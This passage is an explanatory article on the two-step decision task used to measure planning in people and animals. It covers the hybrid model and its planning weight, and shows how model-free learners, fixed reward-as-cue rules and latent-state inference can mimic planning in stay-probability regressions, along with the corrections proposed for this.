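# Model-free strategies that look like planning in the two-step task

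## The two-step task and the hybrid model fitted to it

The two-step task is a decision game that psychologists and neuroscientists use to estimate how much a person or an animal plans ahead. In each round, the player picks one of two options, which leads, partly by chance, to one of two places. The player makes a second move there and wins either a small reward or nothing. A player who knows which option usually leads where should respond to some wins differently from a player who just repeats whatever was rewarded last time. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) introduced the task in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, along with a statistical model, the hybrid model, that summarizes a player's choices in a few numbers, one of which estimates how much planning influenced them.

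Researchers in brain imaging, animal learning and psychiatry adopted both the two-step task and the fitted degree of planning. From 2015 onward, others showed that agents that cannot plan can score high on the same measures, and that people who always plan can appear to plan only part of the time. It is therefore unclear what researchers can infer from the fitted degree of planning about the process behind the choices, which matters whenever they use it as a measurement.

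### Model-free learning and model-based planning

Both kinds of player come from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to act from rewards. A model-free learner estimates the value of an action directly from the rewards that followed it, without representing where the action leads. It keeps one number per action, which is the reward it expects. After each outcome, it calculates the reward prediction error, which is the reward it got minus the reward it expected, and adds a fraction of that error to the number.

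A model-based planner computes an action's value at the time of choice, from the states it expects the action to lead to and the current values of those states. It needs a model of the task and a separate record of each state's current value. In a small task, the model is just a table of how often each action leads to each state.

Suppose a visitor boards the bus marked Market, but a detour that day takes her to the harbour, where she has an excellent lunch. The next day, a purely model-free learner would board the Market bus again, because boarding it was followed by a good lunch. A planner who knows the usual routes would take the Harbour bus instead.

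Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) explain in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that planning takes time and computation, but a planner can immediately apply new information about one part of the environment to every decision it affects. Model-free learning takes very little time or computation at the moment of choice, but it uses experience inefficiently because the learner discards everything about an outcome except its value.

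In most laboratory reward tasks, a model-free learner and a planner would behave alike. If a person chooses between two slot machines and wins on the left one, the win raises both the model-free value of playing left and a planner's estimate of what playing left will bring. Both strategies lead the person to play left again, so an observer can't determine from such choices which strategy the person is using, no matter how many choices are recorded.

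The older way around this problem is outcome devaluation, in which the experimenter changes an outcome's value after learning. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reported experiments with hungry rats that had learned to press a lever for food, which the experimenters then made repellent by pairing it with illness. In the standard test, the animal gets the lever back but pressing no longer produces food, so it can learn nothing new about what pressing yields. An animal that looks ahead to the food should press less, while one that relies on a stored value, which it learned before the illness, should keep pressing. A version with two levers and two flavours, only one devalued, rules out a general loss of appetite as the explanation. Such experiments found that newly learned actions are sensitive to devaluation and that long training can make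 them insensitive, which many took as a shift from planning to habit.

Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) point out in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* that when an animal keeps pressing after devaluation, the experimenter cannot tell whether its habits are strong or its goal-directed control is weak. The devaluation test also comes after learning has finished, so it reveals little about how the behaviour arose. And it yields only one measurement per subject, but neuroscientists who want to relate brain signals to values need hundreds of choices made while the values keep changing.

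### The rules of the task

Daw and colleagues designed a game that poses something like the devaluation problem on every trial. At the first step, the player chooses between two options, A and B, which were Tibetan characters in coloured boxes in the original experiment. The choice leads to one of two second-step states, *a* or *b*, which the players told apart by colour. Option A leads to *a* 70% of the time and to *b* 30% of the time, and option B does the reverse. The more likely transition from each option is called common and the less likely one rare. These probabilities stay fixed for the whole experiment.

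In each of the two second-step states, the player chooses again between two options, each with its own probability of paying out. After every trial, all four probabilities take small random steps (normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.025) between limits of 0.25 and 0.75. This drift keeps the players learning. Under Daw and colleagues' theory, it should also keep planning worthwhile, because stored values become outdated.

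Each participant played 201 trials in three blocks of 67, with two seconds for each response. A win appeared as a pound coin, and participants were paid a fifth of their winnings in real money. Before the task, the experimenters told them that the reward probabilities would change and the transition probabilities would not. They also told them that each first-step option was linked mainly to one of the two second-step states, but not which one. Participants had also played 50 practice trials with different pictures.

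### One trial in numbers

The rare transitions separate the two kinds of player, and a single trial shows how. To keep the arithmetic short, this example gives each second-step state one value. Both states start at 0.5, as do both first-step options for the model-free learner. The learning rate, the fraction of the prediction error that goes into each update, is also 0.5. The player chooses A, a rare transition leads to *b*, and *b* gives a reward of 1.

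The planner updates the value of *b*, which rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75, and then works out the two options afresh:

A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

B is now the better option because it usually leads to *b*, so the planner tends to switch. The direct reward learner, a model-free learner that credits the final reward directly to the first-step choice, raises A's value from 0.5 to 0.75 and leaves B's at 0.5, so it tends to stay with A. If the transition had been common, both would have tended to stay.

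Researchers summarise such tendencies as a stay probability, the proportion of trials on which the player repeats the previous first-step choice. They sort the trials by what happened on the previous one. The table shows the same example in all four cases. Its choice probabilities are calculated from the values using the rule given below, with a sensitivity of 5, close to the value Daw and colleagues found for their typical participant. The mixture gives the planner's values a weight of 0.39 and the direct reward learner's values 0.61.

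| What followed the choice of A | Planner stays | Direct reward learner stays | Mixture stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Rare transition, no reward | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The direct reward learner's tendency to stay depends only on the reward. For the planner, reward makes staying more likely after a common transition and less likely after a rare one. This reward-by-transition interaction is the standard sign of planning in the task. The mixture shows both effects, staying more after rewards in general and more after a rewarded common transition than after a rewarded rare one.

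(In the real game each second-step state has two options and the planner counts only the better of them. A loss on one option therefore lowers the state's value only if that option was the better one, and the pattern over many trials is less regular than in the table.)

The usual way to test for the pattern is a logistic regression. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, write it out with reward R coded as +1 or −1 and transition T as +1 for common and −1 for rare:

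log-odds of staying = b₀ + b₁R + b₂T + b₃RT

A pure direct reward learner has a positive b₁ and a b₃ of zero, and a pure planner has the reverse. These predictions hold for the original reward schedule but can fail under others. For the mixture in the table, b₁ is 0.76 and b₃ is 0.20, which makes the planning part look smaller than its weight of 0.39. This happens because one win shifts the direct reward learner's preference by 0.25 but the planner's by only 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.1, since neither option leads reliably to the place that gave the reward. The regression coefficients therefore don't directly show the balance of the two strategies, which is one reason to fit a model.

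### The hybrid model

The hybrid model runs a model-free learner and a planner on the same experience and adds up their value estimates. In the equations that follow, MF(A) and MB(A) are the model-free and model-based values of first-step option A, Q₂ is the value of the second-step option the player chose, and r is the reward, 1 or 0.

The model-free learner has two prediction errors per trial. The first comes on arrival at the second step, where no money has appeared yet but the player can see whether the place is a promising one. The second comes with the outcome:

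δ₁ = Q₂ − MF(A)

δ₂ = r − Q₂

The second-step value learns from the outcome, Q₂ ← Q₂ + α₂δ₂, where α₂ is a learning rate. The first-step value learns from both errors:

MF(A) ← MF(A) + α₁δ₁ + α₁λδ₂

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls the eligibility trace, a decaying record of the earlier choice that lets a later outcome still affect that choice's value. At λ = 1 the Q₂ terms cancel and the first-step value is updated from the final reward alone, as in the direct reward learner of the example. At λ = 0 it is updated only from the value of the state the choice led to. In the worked trial, where *b* was worth 0.5 on arrival, A would then stay at 0.5, and the win would affect it only after a later visit to *b*. With λ at 0.57, the median in the 2011 data, A would rise to about 0.64. The full algorithm is called SARSA(λ).

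The planner multiplies out the transition probabilities, taking the better option in each state:

MB(A) = P(*a* | A) × best Q₂ in *a* + P(*b* | A) × best Q₂ in *b*

Planner and model-free learner share their second-step values. No further transition follows the second step, so there is nothing left to plan, and the supplement to *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* accordingly sets the two equal there. They can differ only over the first step, where the model takes a weighted average:

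Q(A) = w × MB(A) + (1 − w) × MF(A)

The planning weight w ranges from 0 (entirely model-free) to 1 (entirely model-based) and sets how strongly each valuation counts on every trial. A w of 0.4 means that model-based values get 40% of the weight on each trial, not that the player planned on 40% of trials. A player who did alternate that way might well receive an intermediate w, though, because the model holds the weight constant through the session.

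A softmax rule then turns values into choice probabilities:

P(A) = exp(β[Q(A) + p·rep(A)]) / (exp(β[Q(A) + p·rep(A)]) + exp(β[Q(B) + p·rep(B)]))

Here β sets how strongly values determine choices. At β = 0 the player chooses at random, and as β grows the player chooses the higher-valued option nearly every time. The term rep(A) is 1 if A was also the previous first-step choice and 0 otherwise, so p measures perseveration, the tendency to repeat a choice regardless of the outcome. Without this term, perseveration could distort the other estimates. Daw and colleagues fitted a separate learning rate and β for each step. Together with λ, p and w, these make seven parameters per person.

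The model is fitted by maximum likelihood. For a candidate set of seven parameters, the program goes through one participant's trials in order. At each choice, it computes the probability that the model assigns to the option the participant took, given everything that had happened to them so far, and then updates the model's values with the real outcome. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the log-likelihood, and a search routine varies the seven parameters to maximize it. Some researchers add prior distributions that pull extreme estimates toward plausible ones. *Cost-Benefit Arbitration* restarted the search from 100 random points per participant to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution.

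The fitted w is the weight at which the hybrid model assigns the highest probability to a person's choices. The fit uses only choices, transitions and rewards, with no record of what the person considered before choosing.

### The 2011 results

Seventeen healthy adults played the game in a brain scanner, and their choices showed both patterns. They were more likely overall to repeat a first-stage choice after a reward (p < 10⁻⁸), and there was also a reward-by-transition interaction (p < 0.00005). The interaction ruled out the pure reinforcement strategy that Daw and colleagues had simulated. Transition type by itself made no difference, and people generally tended to repeat their choices. The effect of reward was positive for 14 of the 17 people and the interaction for 10, with 7 showing both.

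The hybrid model gave a median w of 0.39, with the middle half of participants between 0.29 and 0.59. The estimate depends somewhat on the fitting method, and the mean was 0.51 when the researchers refitted the data for the brain analysis with all parameters except w shared across the group. The model did not predict choices closely. For the median participant, the log-likelihood works out to an average probability of about 0.60 for each choice made, compared with 0.50 for guessing. That is well above chance for a task with so much randomness, but it leaves plenty of behaviour for other accounts to explain.

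Daw and colleagues compared the hybrid with four restricted versions of itself: the model-free learner alone, the planner alone, and hybrids with λ fixed at 0 or at 1. Across the whole group, the hybrid was decisively better than each of them. The evidence was weaker for individuals. A likelihood ratio test supported the hybrid over the model-free learner alone for only 5 of the 17 participants, though a Bayesian comparison supported it for 11. In an analysis that allowed different people to follow different models, an estimated 48% followed the hybrid and 18% were purely model-free.

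Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, tracks reward prediction errors. The study's main purpose was to test the prevailing theory that these errors come from a model-free system, which does not use the task's structure. The researchers first computed the prediction errors that a purely model-free learner would make on each trial, then how those errors would change if the predictions came from the planner. The second series explained additional striatal activity on both sides of the brain, which it should not have done if the signal were purely model-free. In the right ventral striatum, this planning component was larger in people whose choices looked more planned, as measured by w (r² = 0.28). A second analysis, of activity at the start of each trial, found an effect of the previous reward but no significant interaction for the group as a whole (p > 0.4), although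 the individual interactions again correlated with w. With only 17 people, these correlations are imprecise, and Daw and colleagues acknowledge that the blood-oxygen signal measured by the scanner cannot be attributed to dopamine alone.

They concluded that people use both strategies in the task, in proportions that vary from person to person, and that the brain does not contain a model-free learner isolated from the planner. In their discussion, they suggested that a planner could supply the prediction errors that train a model-free system, which would then store the planner's recommendations and carry them out later "without additional planning". If so, choices that reflect the task's structure need not come from planning done at the time.

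### From one experiment to a standard measure

Gillan and colleagues found evidence in a 2015 experiment that the score relates to the older test. Ninety people recruited online played two interleaved two-step games, one for gold coins and one for silver. After 200 trials the experimenters announced that the container for one colour was full, so further coins of that colour were worthless. Every choice still cost a cent, and the results were now hidden. People with a larger reward-by-transition interaction during learning were better at not playing for the worthless coins (p = 0.003), while the size of the plain reward effect did not predict this. This is good reason to think the interaction reflects something about goal-directed behaviour. But the finding is a correlation between people, and it could arise because attentive participants do well on both measures, although the analysis accounted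 for how often each person had failed the comprehension test.

Psychiatry researchers were drawn to the task by an old idea, that compulsions are habits that planning fails to restrain. Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, tested this idea online in 548 members of the general public and then in another 1,413. In the first group, each standard deviation increase in score on a questionnaire for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) went with a 14% smaller interaction. This result was barely significant (p = 0.049), but it held up in the second group. The second group also answered 209 items about nine kinds of symptom, which a factor analysis sorted into three dimensions according to which items rose and fall together. One dimension, named "Compulsive Behavior and Intrusive Thought", went with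 a 17% smaller interaction per standard deviation, after adjustment for age, sex and IQ. The dimension combining anxiety and depression showed no such link.

Fox, Teckentrup and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology*, pooled five two-step data sets with 4,990 people, including the 1,413 mentioned earlier, and found the association in each data set. It was small, accounting on average for a little over 1% of the variation between people. In the 285 patients with OCD, generalised anxiety disorder or both studied in *Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity*, self-reported compulsivity was associated with lower planning scores, but a diagnosis of OCD was not.

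The task has also been turned into a smartphone game. In *Using smartphones to optimise and scale-up the assessment of model-based planning* (2023), Donegan, Brown and colleagues had 5,005 volunteers shoot at diamonds with balls drawn from two containers. They call the interaction coefficient the "model-based index". It averaged 0.30 in players who saw 80/20 transitions and 0.22 in those who saw 70/30, a difference that Donegan and colleagues count as more model-based planning. The difference could also come from the transition probabilities themselves. By the arithmetic of the worked trial, a planner's response to a win grows with the gap between the two probabilities, which is 0.6 in the 80/20 version and 0.4 in the 70/30 version, so the index should be higher in the 80/20 version even if players plan no more.

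Researchers still use the planning weight, w. Dück, Overmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control*, used it as their behavioural marker of planning in 236 people and found that it did not predict who gave in to everyday temptations. Modellers also still use the hybrid as a baseline for new accounts of two-step data, as in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026). In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a 2025 study of alcohol use disorder, the mean weight was 0.63, which the researchers interpreted as a mixture of the two strategies, as Daw and colleagues had interpreted 0.39. In a common check called parameter recovery, they simulated players with known weights, fitted the model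 to the simulated choices, and found that fitted and true weights correlated at 0.82. This shows that the method can recover w when the hybrid model produced the choices, but it does not test how the method performs when some other process produced them.

The usual interpretation holds only if that other process is not at work. Researchers who find a positive reward-by-transition interaction, or a high fitted w, infer that the player worked out, at the time of choosing, where each option would lead. The 2011 data support only the conclusion that reinforcement of the first-step choice cannot by itself account for what people did. All five models in that comparison were built from the same model-free learner and the same planner, and comparing likelihoods can only rank the models included. In the worked trial, A led to *b* by the rare transition and *b* gave a reward. A player who had learned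 only the rule "after a win in *b*, choose B" would switch to B just as the planner does, without considering where B leads.

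## A reward learner that shows the planning pattern by correlation

A player who follows the rule "after a win in *b*, choose B" takes into account where the reward was. A direct reward learner registers only what it chose and whether it won, but Akam and colleagues found that it can also produce a strong reward-by-transition interaction. This effect is tiny in the original task but large in a simplified version they designed to make planning worth the effort.

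### Why experimenters changed the task

Planning wins no more often than direct reward learning in the original task. Akam and colleagues tuned a simulated planner and a simulated direct reward learner to win as often as possible. The reward learner won on 55.8% of trials and the planner on 55.7%. An agent that chose at random at the first step and learned only at the second did about as well, and one that chose at random at both steps won half the time. People who have been told the rules tend to plan anyway. Animals are less willing to use a demanding strategy that wins little more often than chance, and they often pick the same option every time or alternate between the two.

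Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, checked whether this result depended on how the agents were tuned. They simulated hybrid-model agents with 11 planning weights from 0 to 1, at many combinations of learning rate and sensitivity. The planning weight made almost no difference to winnings at any combination.

They traced this to five features of the task. The reward probabilities stay between 0.25 and 0.75, so two options differ by only about 1/6 on average. The probabilities also drift slowly enough for a model-free learner to keep up. Rare transitions often take the planner to the wrong state, and the second choice, which both strategies make the same way, reduces the importance of the first. Finally, a single win or loss carries little information about an option's value. Changing any one of these features barely strengthened the relation between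 planning weight and winnings, but changing all five made it about 230 times stronger.

Human data agreed with the simulations. Kool and colleagues analysed data from 381 online participants and found that the fitted weight was not reliably related to winnings in the original task (r = 0.10) but was in their redesigned task (r = 0.55). The median weight was also higher in the redesigned task (0.48 compared with 0.27). That could mean people plan more when planning earns them more, though the redesigned task also differed in other ways, such as including losses.

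Akam and colleagues' redesign, which they call the reduced task, stays closer to the original. Common transitions happen 80% of the time instead of 70%, and each second-step state has only one option. One state gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials.

A first-step choice is correct if its common transition leads to the state that is currently better. In the reduced task, a correct choice wins with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and an incorrect one with probability 0.32. The tuned planner won 64.9% of trials and the tuned reward learner 59.4%, so the planner chose correctly about 91% of the time and the reward learner about 76%. Kool and colleagues found that planning increases reward mainly for players with a low learning rate and a high sensitivity, so many real participants might gain less from it.

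### Where the false interaction comes from

Akam and colleagues simulated 10 sessions of 10,000 trials and ran the standard regression on the reward learner's choices. In the reduced task, they found a reward-by-transition interaction (P < 10⁻¹⁰) that persisted across a wide range of parameter settings. Yet the reward learner updates its values the same way after common and rare transitions. If it stays more often after a rewarded common transition than after a rewarded rare one, its values must already have differed at the start of those trials.

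They differ because the strength of the learner's preference at the start of a trial is related to whether it will choose correctly. A strong preference usually means that the learner has been winning repeatedly with one option, which is usually the correct one. Soon after a swap, as the old preference fades and a new one forms, the two values are close together and mistakes are more common. The softmax rule also makes the learner sometimes pick the lower-valued option, and those choices are more often wrong. On average, therefore, the chosen option's value is higher relative to the other's when the choice is correct.

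Whether the choice is correct also affects how likely each combination of transition and reward is. After a correct choice, the rare transition leads to the bad state, so a rewarded rare transition happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. After an incorrect choice, the rare transition leads to the good state, and the chance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. If half of all choices are correct, only 20% of the trials with a rewarded rare transition began with a correct choice. For rewarded common transitions, the chances are 64% after a correct choice and 16% after an incorrect one, so 80% of those trials began with a correct choice.

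The table gives all four cases. Its last column assumes that if the choice is correct, the chosen option starts the trial with a value of 0.6 and the other with 0.4, and that if the choice is incorrect, both start at 0.5. The learning rate is 0.5 and the sensitivity is 5, as in the earlier example.

| What followed the choice | Chance after a correct choice | Chance after an incorrect choice | Share of these trials with a correct choice | Reward learner stays |
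|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.64 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.86 |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.04 | 0.16 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.16 | 0.64 | 20% | 0.25 |
| Rare transition, no reward | 0.16 | 0.04 | 80% | 0.35 |

After a rewarded correct choice, the chosen option's value rises to 0.8 while the other stays at 0.4, so the learner repeats the choice with probability 0.88. After a rewarded incorrect choice, the values are 0.75 and 0.5, and the probability of repeating is 0.78. Most trials with a rewarded common transition are correct choices, so their average stay probability is 0.86, compared with 0.80 for trials with a rewarded rare transition. The transition does not influence the learner and only helps an observer guess how strong the learner's preference already was.

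The result looks like that of the earlier mixture of the two strategies. The interaction coefficient is 0.22 here and was 0.20 for the mixture, which did include planning. The starting values here are invented but not extreme, and an experimenter who had only the regression would conclude that this learner plans a fair amount.

The effect does not depend on the blocks. Akam and colleagues also found it when the reward probabilities drifted at random between 0 and 1, and when they stayed fixed at 0.8 and 0.2. It disappeared when both states gave rewards half the time, because neither option was correct.

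In the original task, the same simulation gave an interaction that was statistically detectable (P = 0.01) but very small. Suppose the better state pays off with probability 0.625 and the worse one with 0.375, each halfway between the middle and the end of the permitted range. If half of all choices are correct, 62.5% of rewarded common transitions and 37.5% of rewarded rare ones follow a correct choice, a much weaker contrast than 80% and 20%. The learner's values also indicate the correct option less reliably, because a correct choice wins with probability 0.55 and an incorrect one with 0.45. Akam and colleagues concluded that the effect is not relevant to the stay-probability analyses in existing human studies of the original task.

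That seems right for the original task on average, but a purely model-free agent could still show the interaction under a particular sequence of reward probabilities. In a randomly generated sequence, for example, one second-step option might stay the best for most of the session. Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, chose their three sequences in advance for this reason.

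### Correcting the regression

Akam and colleagues tested a correction that they credit to Smittenaar and colleagues, which adds one predictor to the regression:

log-odds of staying = b₀ + b₁R + b₂T + b₃RT + b₄C

Here C is positive if the previous choice was correct and negative if it was not, so b₄ measures a tendency to repeat correct choices. The experimenter can calculate C from the reward probabilities, which the experimenter sets. The correction works because the learner's starting values are related to the events of the trial only through whether the choice was correct. Among only correct or only incorrect choices, a strong preference does not make any transition or outcome more likely.

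With the extra predictor, the reward learner's interaction in the reduced task was no longer significant (P = 0.67), while the planner's still was (P < 10⁻¹²). Model-free learners with other values of λ, the parameter that sets how strongly the final reward directly affects the first-step value, also had no positive interaction coefficient in the corrected regression. At λ = 0, the coefficient was negative.

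However, the planner's coefficient did fall by 32.3%. A planner's preferences at the start of a trial are also related to its correctness, so part of its original interaction had the same source as the reward learner's. The size of an uncorrected coefficient is therefore misleading even when the player is planning. The correction may also require more trials, because C and the interaction term tend to rise and fall together, which makes their separate effects harder to estimate.

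A yes-or-no version of C is also too crude when reward probabilities drift, because the correct choice may be much better than the other or only slightly better. In the drifting version of the reduced task, the yes-or-no version shrank the false interaction but did not remove it (P < 10⁻³). Akam and colleagues replaced it with a graded predictor, the reward probability of the state that the chosen option usually leads to minus that of the state that the other option usually leads to. The false interaction then disappeared (P = 0.78).

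A lagged regression, which predicts a choice from the events of several earlier trials, also addresses the problem. The learner's starting values came from the outcomes of earlier trials, so including those outcomes leaves less for the latest transition to explain. For the simulated reward learner, a win on any recent trial favoured repeating that trial's choice after either kind of transition, and this effect faded smoothly with time. Animal researchers have since used similar corrections. For example, the regression in a mouse study, *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, includes extra predictors for correlations across trials.

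Researchers can also fit the hybrid model, which tracks a player's estimated values from trial to trial and so accounts for the starting values. Kool and colleagues had to rely on it in their redesigned task, where each trial begins with one of two pairs of options and both pairs lead to the same two places. Their simulated model-free learner also stayed with the same destination after a win with the other pair, even though only a planner should carry over what it learned from one pair to the other. Wins tend to come when a destination has been giving high rewards for a while, and by then the learner has already learned to go there from both pairs. Stay probabilities could not separate this learner from a mixture of planning and model-free learning. The fitted weights did better, correlating at 0.68 with the true weights of 200 simulated players.

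Fitting the model does not help, though, if players depart from it in a way that changes the fitted parameters. Kastner, Yokota and colleagues (2026), in *The choice-wide behavioral association study*, re-examined the 2016 online data that had linked compulsivity to less planning. More compulsive people more often switched options after a common transition and a reward, when both a planner and a reward learner would tend to stay. The researchers then simulated players who differed in how often they made such choices but not in how much they planned. In 86% of 50 simulated data sets, the fitted planning parameter was still significantly correlated with compulsivity. This error leads to the same kind of mistaken conclusion as the one in the reduced task, but has a different cause.

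### How other task changes alter the expected patterns

Feher da Silva and Hare kept the original 70/30 transitions and changed only the rewards. Simulated model-free learners showed the interaction when one second-step state gave a reward with a fixed probability of 0.8 and the other with 0.2. They did not show it when every reward probability was fixed at 0.5, so the two strategies can be told apart even when the rewards do not drift.

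The false interaction was larger when λ was 0.6 than when it was 1. With λ below 1, the first-step option also gains value from the state it leads to, which strengthens the learner's preference for the option that usually leads to the better state. Feher da Silva and Hare removed the effect by adding two control variables to the regression, one for the player's first-step choice and one for the second-step state that followed. These controls account for a fixed preference for one option, so they suit a task in which the same state is always better. When the better state keeps changing, the "correct" predictor is more suitable.

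How quickly the reward probabilities change also affects whether a model-free learner shows the planning pattern. Miller, Brody and Botvinick had warned in *Identifying Model-Based and Model-Free Patterns in Behavior on Multi-Step Tasks*, based on simulations, that the usual analyses could be confounded. Feher da Silva and Hare showed that the cause in that simplified task was slow change, rather than having only one option in each second-step state. The two reward probabilities swapped with a chance of only 0.02 per trial, and never within 10 trials of the last swap. When Feher da Silva and Hare raised the chance to 0.2, the model-free learner's usual pattern returned.

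But fast drift is not enough to prevent the false interaction. In the drifting version of the reduced task, the steps were four times as large as in the original, and Akam and colleagues still found a strong false interaction. The probabilities could range from 0 to 1, so one state could stay much better than the other for long enough to shape the learner's preference.

Changes to the rewards can alter a planner's pattern too. A planner's first-step preference depends on the difference between the values of the two second-step states. Suppose both states give a reward with probability 0.8, the planner values both at 0.8, and its learning rate is 0.5. If it chooses A, reaches *a* by the common transition and wins, the value of *a* rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1. If it reaches *b* by the rare transition and loses, the value of *b* falls by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Both events favour choosing A again,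 but the surprising loss does so four times as strongly.

The planner is therefore more likely to stay after rare transitions in general, in addition to showing the usual interaction. Feher da Silva and Hare proved that the type of transition has an effect of its own whenever the two state values do not add up to 1. The planner stays more after rare transitions if the sum is above 1, and more after common ones if it is below 1. If the values are V(*a*) and V(*b*), the regression coefficients are related by

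b₂ = (1 − V(*a*) − V(*b*)) × b₃

With both values at 0.8, the transition coefficient is −0.6 times the interaction coefficient. The extra control variables cannot remove this transition effect. In such a task, however, the model-free learner responds only to reward, so the original regression still separates the two strategies. A researcher who expected planners to show only the interaction might mistake the transition effect for a sign of another strategy.

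Feher da Silva and Hare advise researchers to simulate both strategies on the exact task they plan to use, and to run the planned analysis on the simulated choices, before collecting data. The simulation also shows whether the strategies differ often enough in their choices for any analysis to tell them apart.

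## Fixed rules and stored predictions that imitate a planner

Simulating a planner and a direct reward learner in advance shows whether an analysis can tell those two apart, but a player may be using another strategy. Akam and colleagues simulated two agents that base each choice on where recent rewards came from, without predicting where an option will lead. Other researchers have studied a third agent, which stores predictions of where each option will lead and looks them up when it chooses. All three show the reward-by-transition interaction, and the correction that distinguished the direct reward learner from a planner does not distinguish these agents from one. The correction removes the effect of preferences a player had before the trial began, but these agents change their next choice because of where the last reward was.

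### A rule based on how the last trial ended

In the reduced task, the better second-step state stays the better one for 50 trials at a time, so the way one trial ends carries information about the next choice. A win in *a* suggests that *a* is currently the better state, and A is the option that usually leads there. The reward-as-cue strategy is a fixed rule that covers the four ways a trial can end:

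| How the last trial ended | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Reward in *a* | A |
| No reward in *a* | B |
| Reward in *b* | B |
| No reward in *b* | A |

A player can follow the rule by remembering only how the last trial ended, without knowing why the rule works.

Akam and colleagues' agent acquires it by ordinary model-free learning. The agent treats the choice between A and B as four different choices, one for each row of the table, and keeps a separate value for each option in each row, which makes eight values. After each trial it updates only the value of the option it chose in the row it was in:

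Q(row, option) ← Q(row, option) + α[r − Q(row, option)]

This is the direct reward learner's update, applied to a finer description of the situation.

The values come to favour the rule because following it wins more often. Suppose the agent is still choosing at random and has just won in *a*. The chance that *a* is the better state is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. A correct choice wins with probability 0.68 and an incorrect one with 0.32, so choosing A next will win with probability 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.61, and choosing B with 0.39. The other rows have the same gap. After enough trials the eight values settle near these figures, or slightly closer together because the reward probabilities sometimes swap between trials.

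From then on the values barely change, even when the reward probabilities swap. After a swap, more of the agent's wins come in *b*, which puts it in a different row of the table. The rule also wins fairly often. Whichever second-step state the player reaches, the outcome indicates the better state 80% of the time. Allowing for the swaps, a player who always follows the rule therefore chooses correctly on about 79% of trials and wins on about 60.4% of all trials. The tuned direct reward learner wins on 59.4% and the tuned planner on 64.9%. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, the rule also won more often than the model-free learners with λ at 1 and at 0.

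The rule produces the planning pattern exactly. If the last choice was A, it repeats A after a reward in *a*, the common destination, and switches to B after a reward in *b*, the rare one. Without a reward, it switches to B after *a* and repeats A after *b*. The same pattern follows a choice of B, for which *b* is the common destination. Adding the "correct" predictor to the regression does not change this result, because the rule responds the same way whether or not the previous choice was correct.

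A lagged regression does distinguish the reward-as-cue agent from a planner. For each of several earlier trials, Akam and colleagues' version has four predictors, one for each combination of transition and reward. The coefficient for a rewarded rare transition two trials back, for example, measures how much that event favours repeating the choice made on that trial. A planner's value for *a* is a running average of the outcomes there. With a learning rate of 0.5, the latest outcome in *a* has a weight of 0.5, the one before it 0.25 and the one before that 0.125. The planner's coefficients therefore show the planning pattern at every lag and shrink smoothly as the lag increases. The reward-as-cue agent's coefficients show the pattern for the last trial but no effect of earlier trials.

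Suppose a player wins three times in *a* and then gets nothing there. If the planner's value for *a* started at 0.5, the wins raise it to 0.94 and the loss lowers it to 0.47. If *b* is worth less than 0.47, the planner still prefers A. The reward-as-cue agent now prefers B, as it would have without the three wins.

In the original task, the rule improves the chance of winning so little that a player could hardly discover it. If the chance of winning is 0.625 in the better state and 0.375 in the worse one, then after a win in *a*, choosing A gives a 0.5125 chance of winning, compared with 0.4875 for B. One participant's 201 trials would provide about 25 outcomes for each of the eight values, and chance alone typically moves an average of 25 outcomes by about 0.1, four times the 0.025 gap between A and B. The simulated agent still showed the interaction in the original task, but only weakly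 (P = 0.01).

Akam and colleagues also doubt that people in most published studies used such rules, since those people played few trials and knew from the start how the task works. Heavily trained animals are more likely to use these rules. They readily learn to use sensory signals as cues for what to do next, and a reward in a particular place could be one such cue.

### Inferring which state is better

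The reward-as-cue strategy uses only the last trial. A latent-state strategy instead keeps a running estimate of which second-step state is currently better and follows a fixed rule, choosing A if *a* is probably better and B if *b* is. It is called "latent" because the player can never see directly which state is better and has to infer it from the rewards.

*Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* gives weekends as an everyday example of such inferences. The world looks the same when people wake up on Saturday, but they recognise that the day is different and already know what to do, so they don't relearn the value of going to work each time.

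Akam and colleagues' agent updates its estimate by Bayes' rule. Let p be the probability that *a* is the better state. After an outcome, the new probability is

p′ = p × L(*a*) / [p × L(*a*) + (1 − p) × L(*b*)]

where L(*a*) is the probability of that outcome if *a* is the better state, and L(*b*) its probability if *b* is. The agent then allows for the possibility that the reward probabilities have swapped since the outcome:

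p″ = (1 − ω) × p′ + ω × (1 − p′)

Here ω is the chance of a swap per trial, which is 0.02 if swaps come every 50 trials on average.

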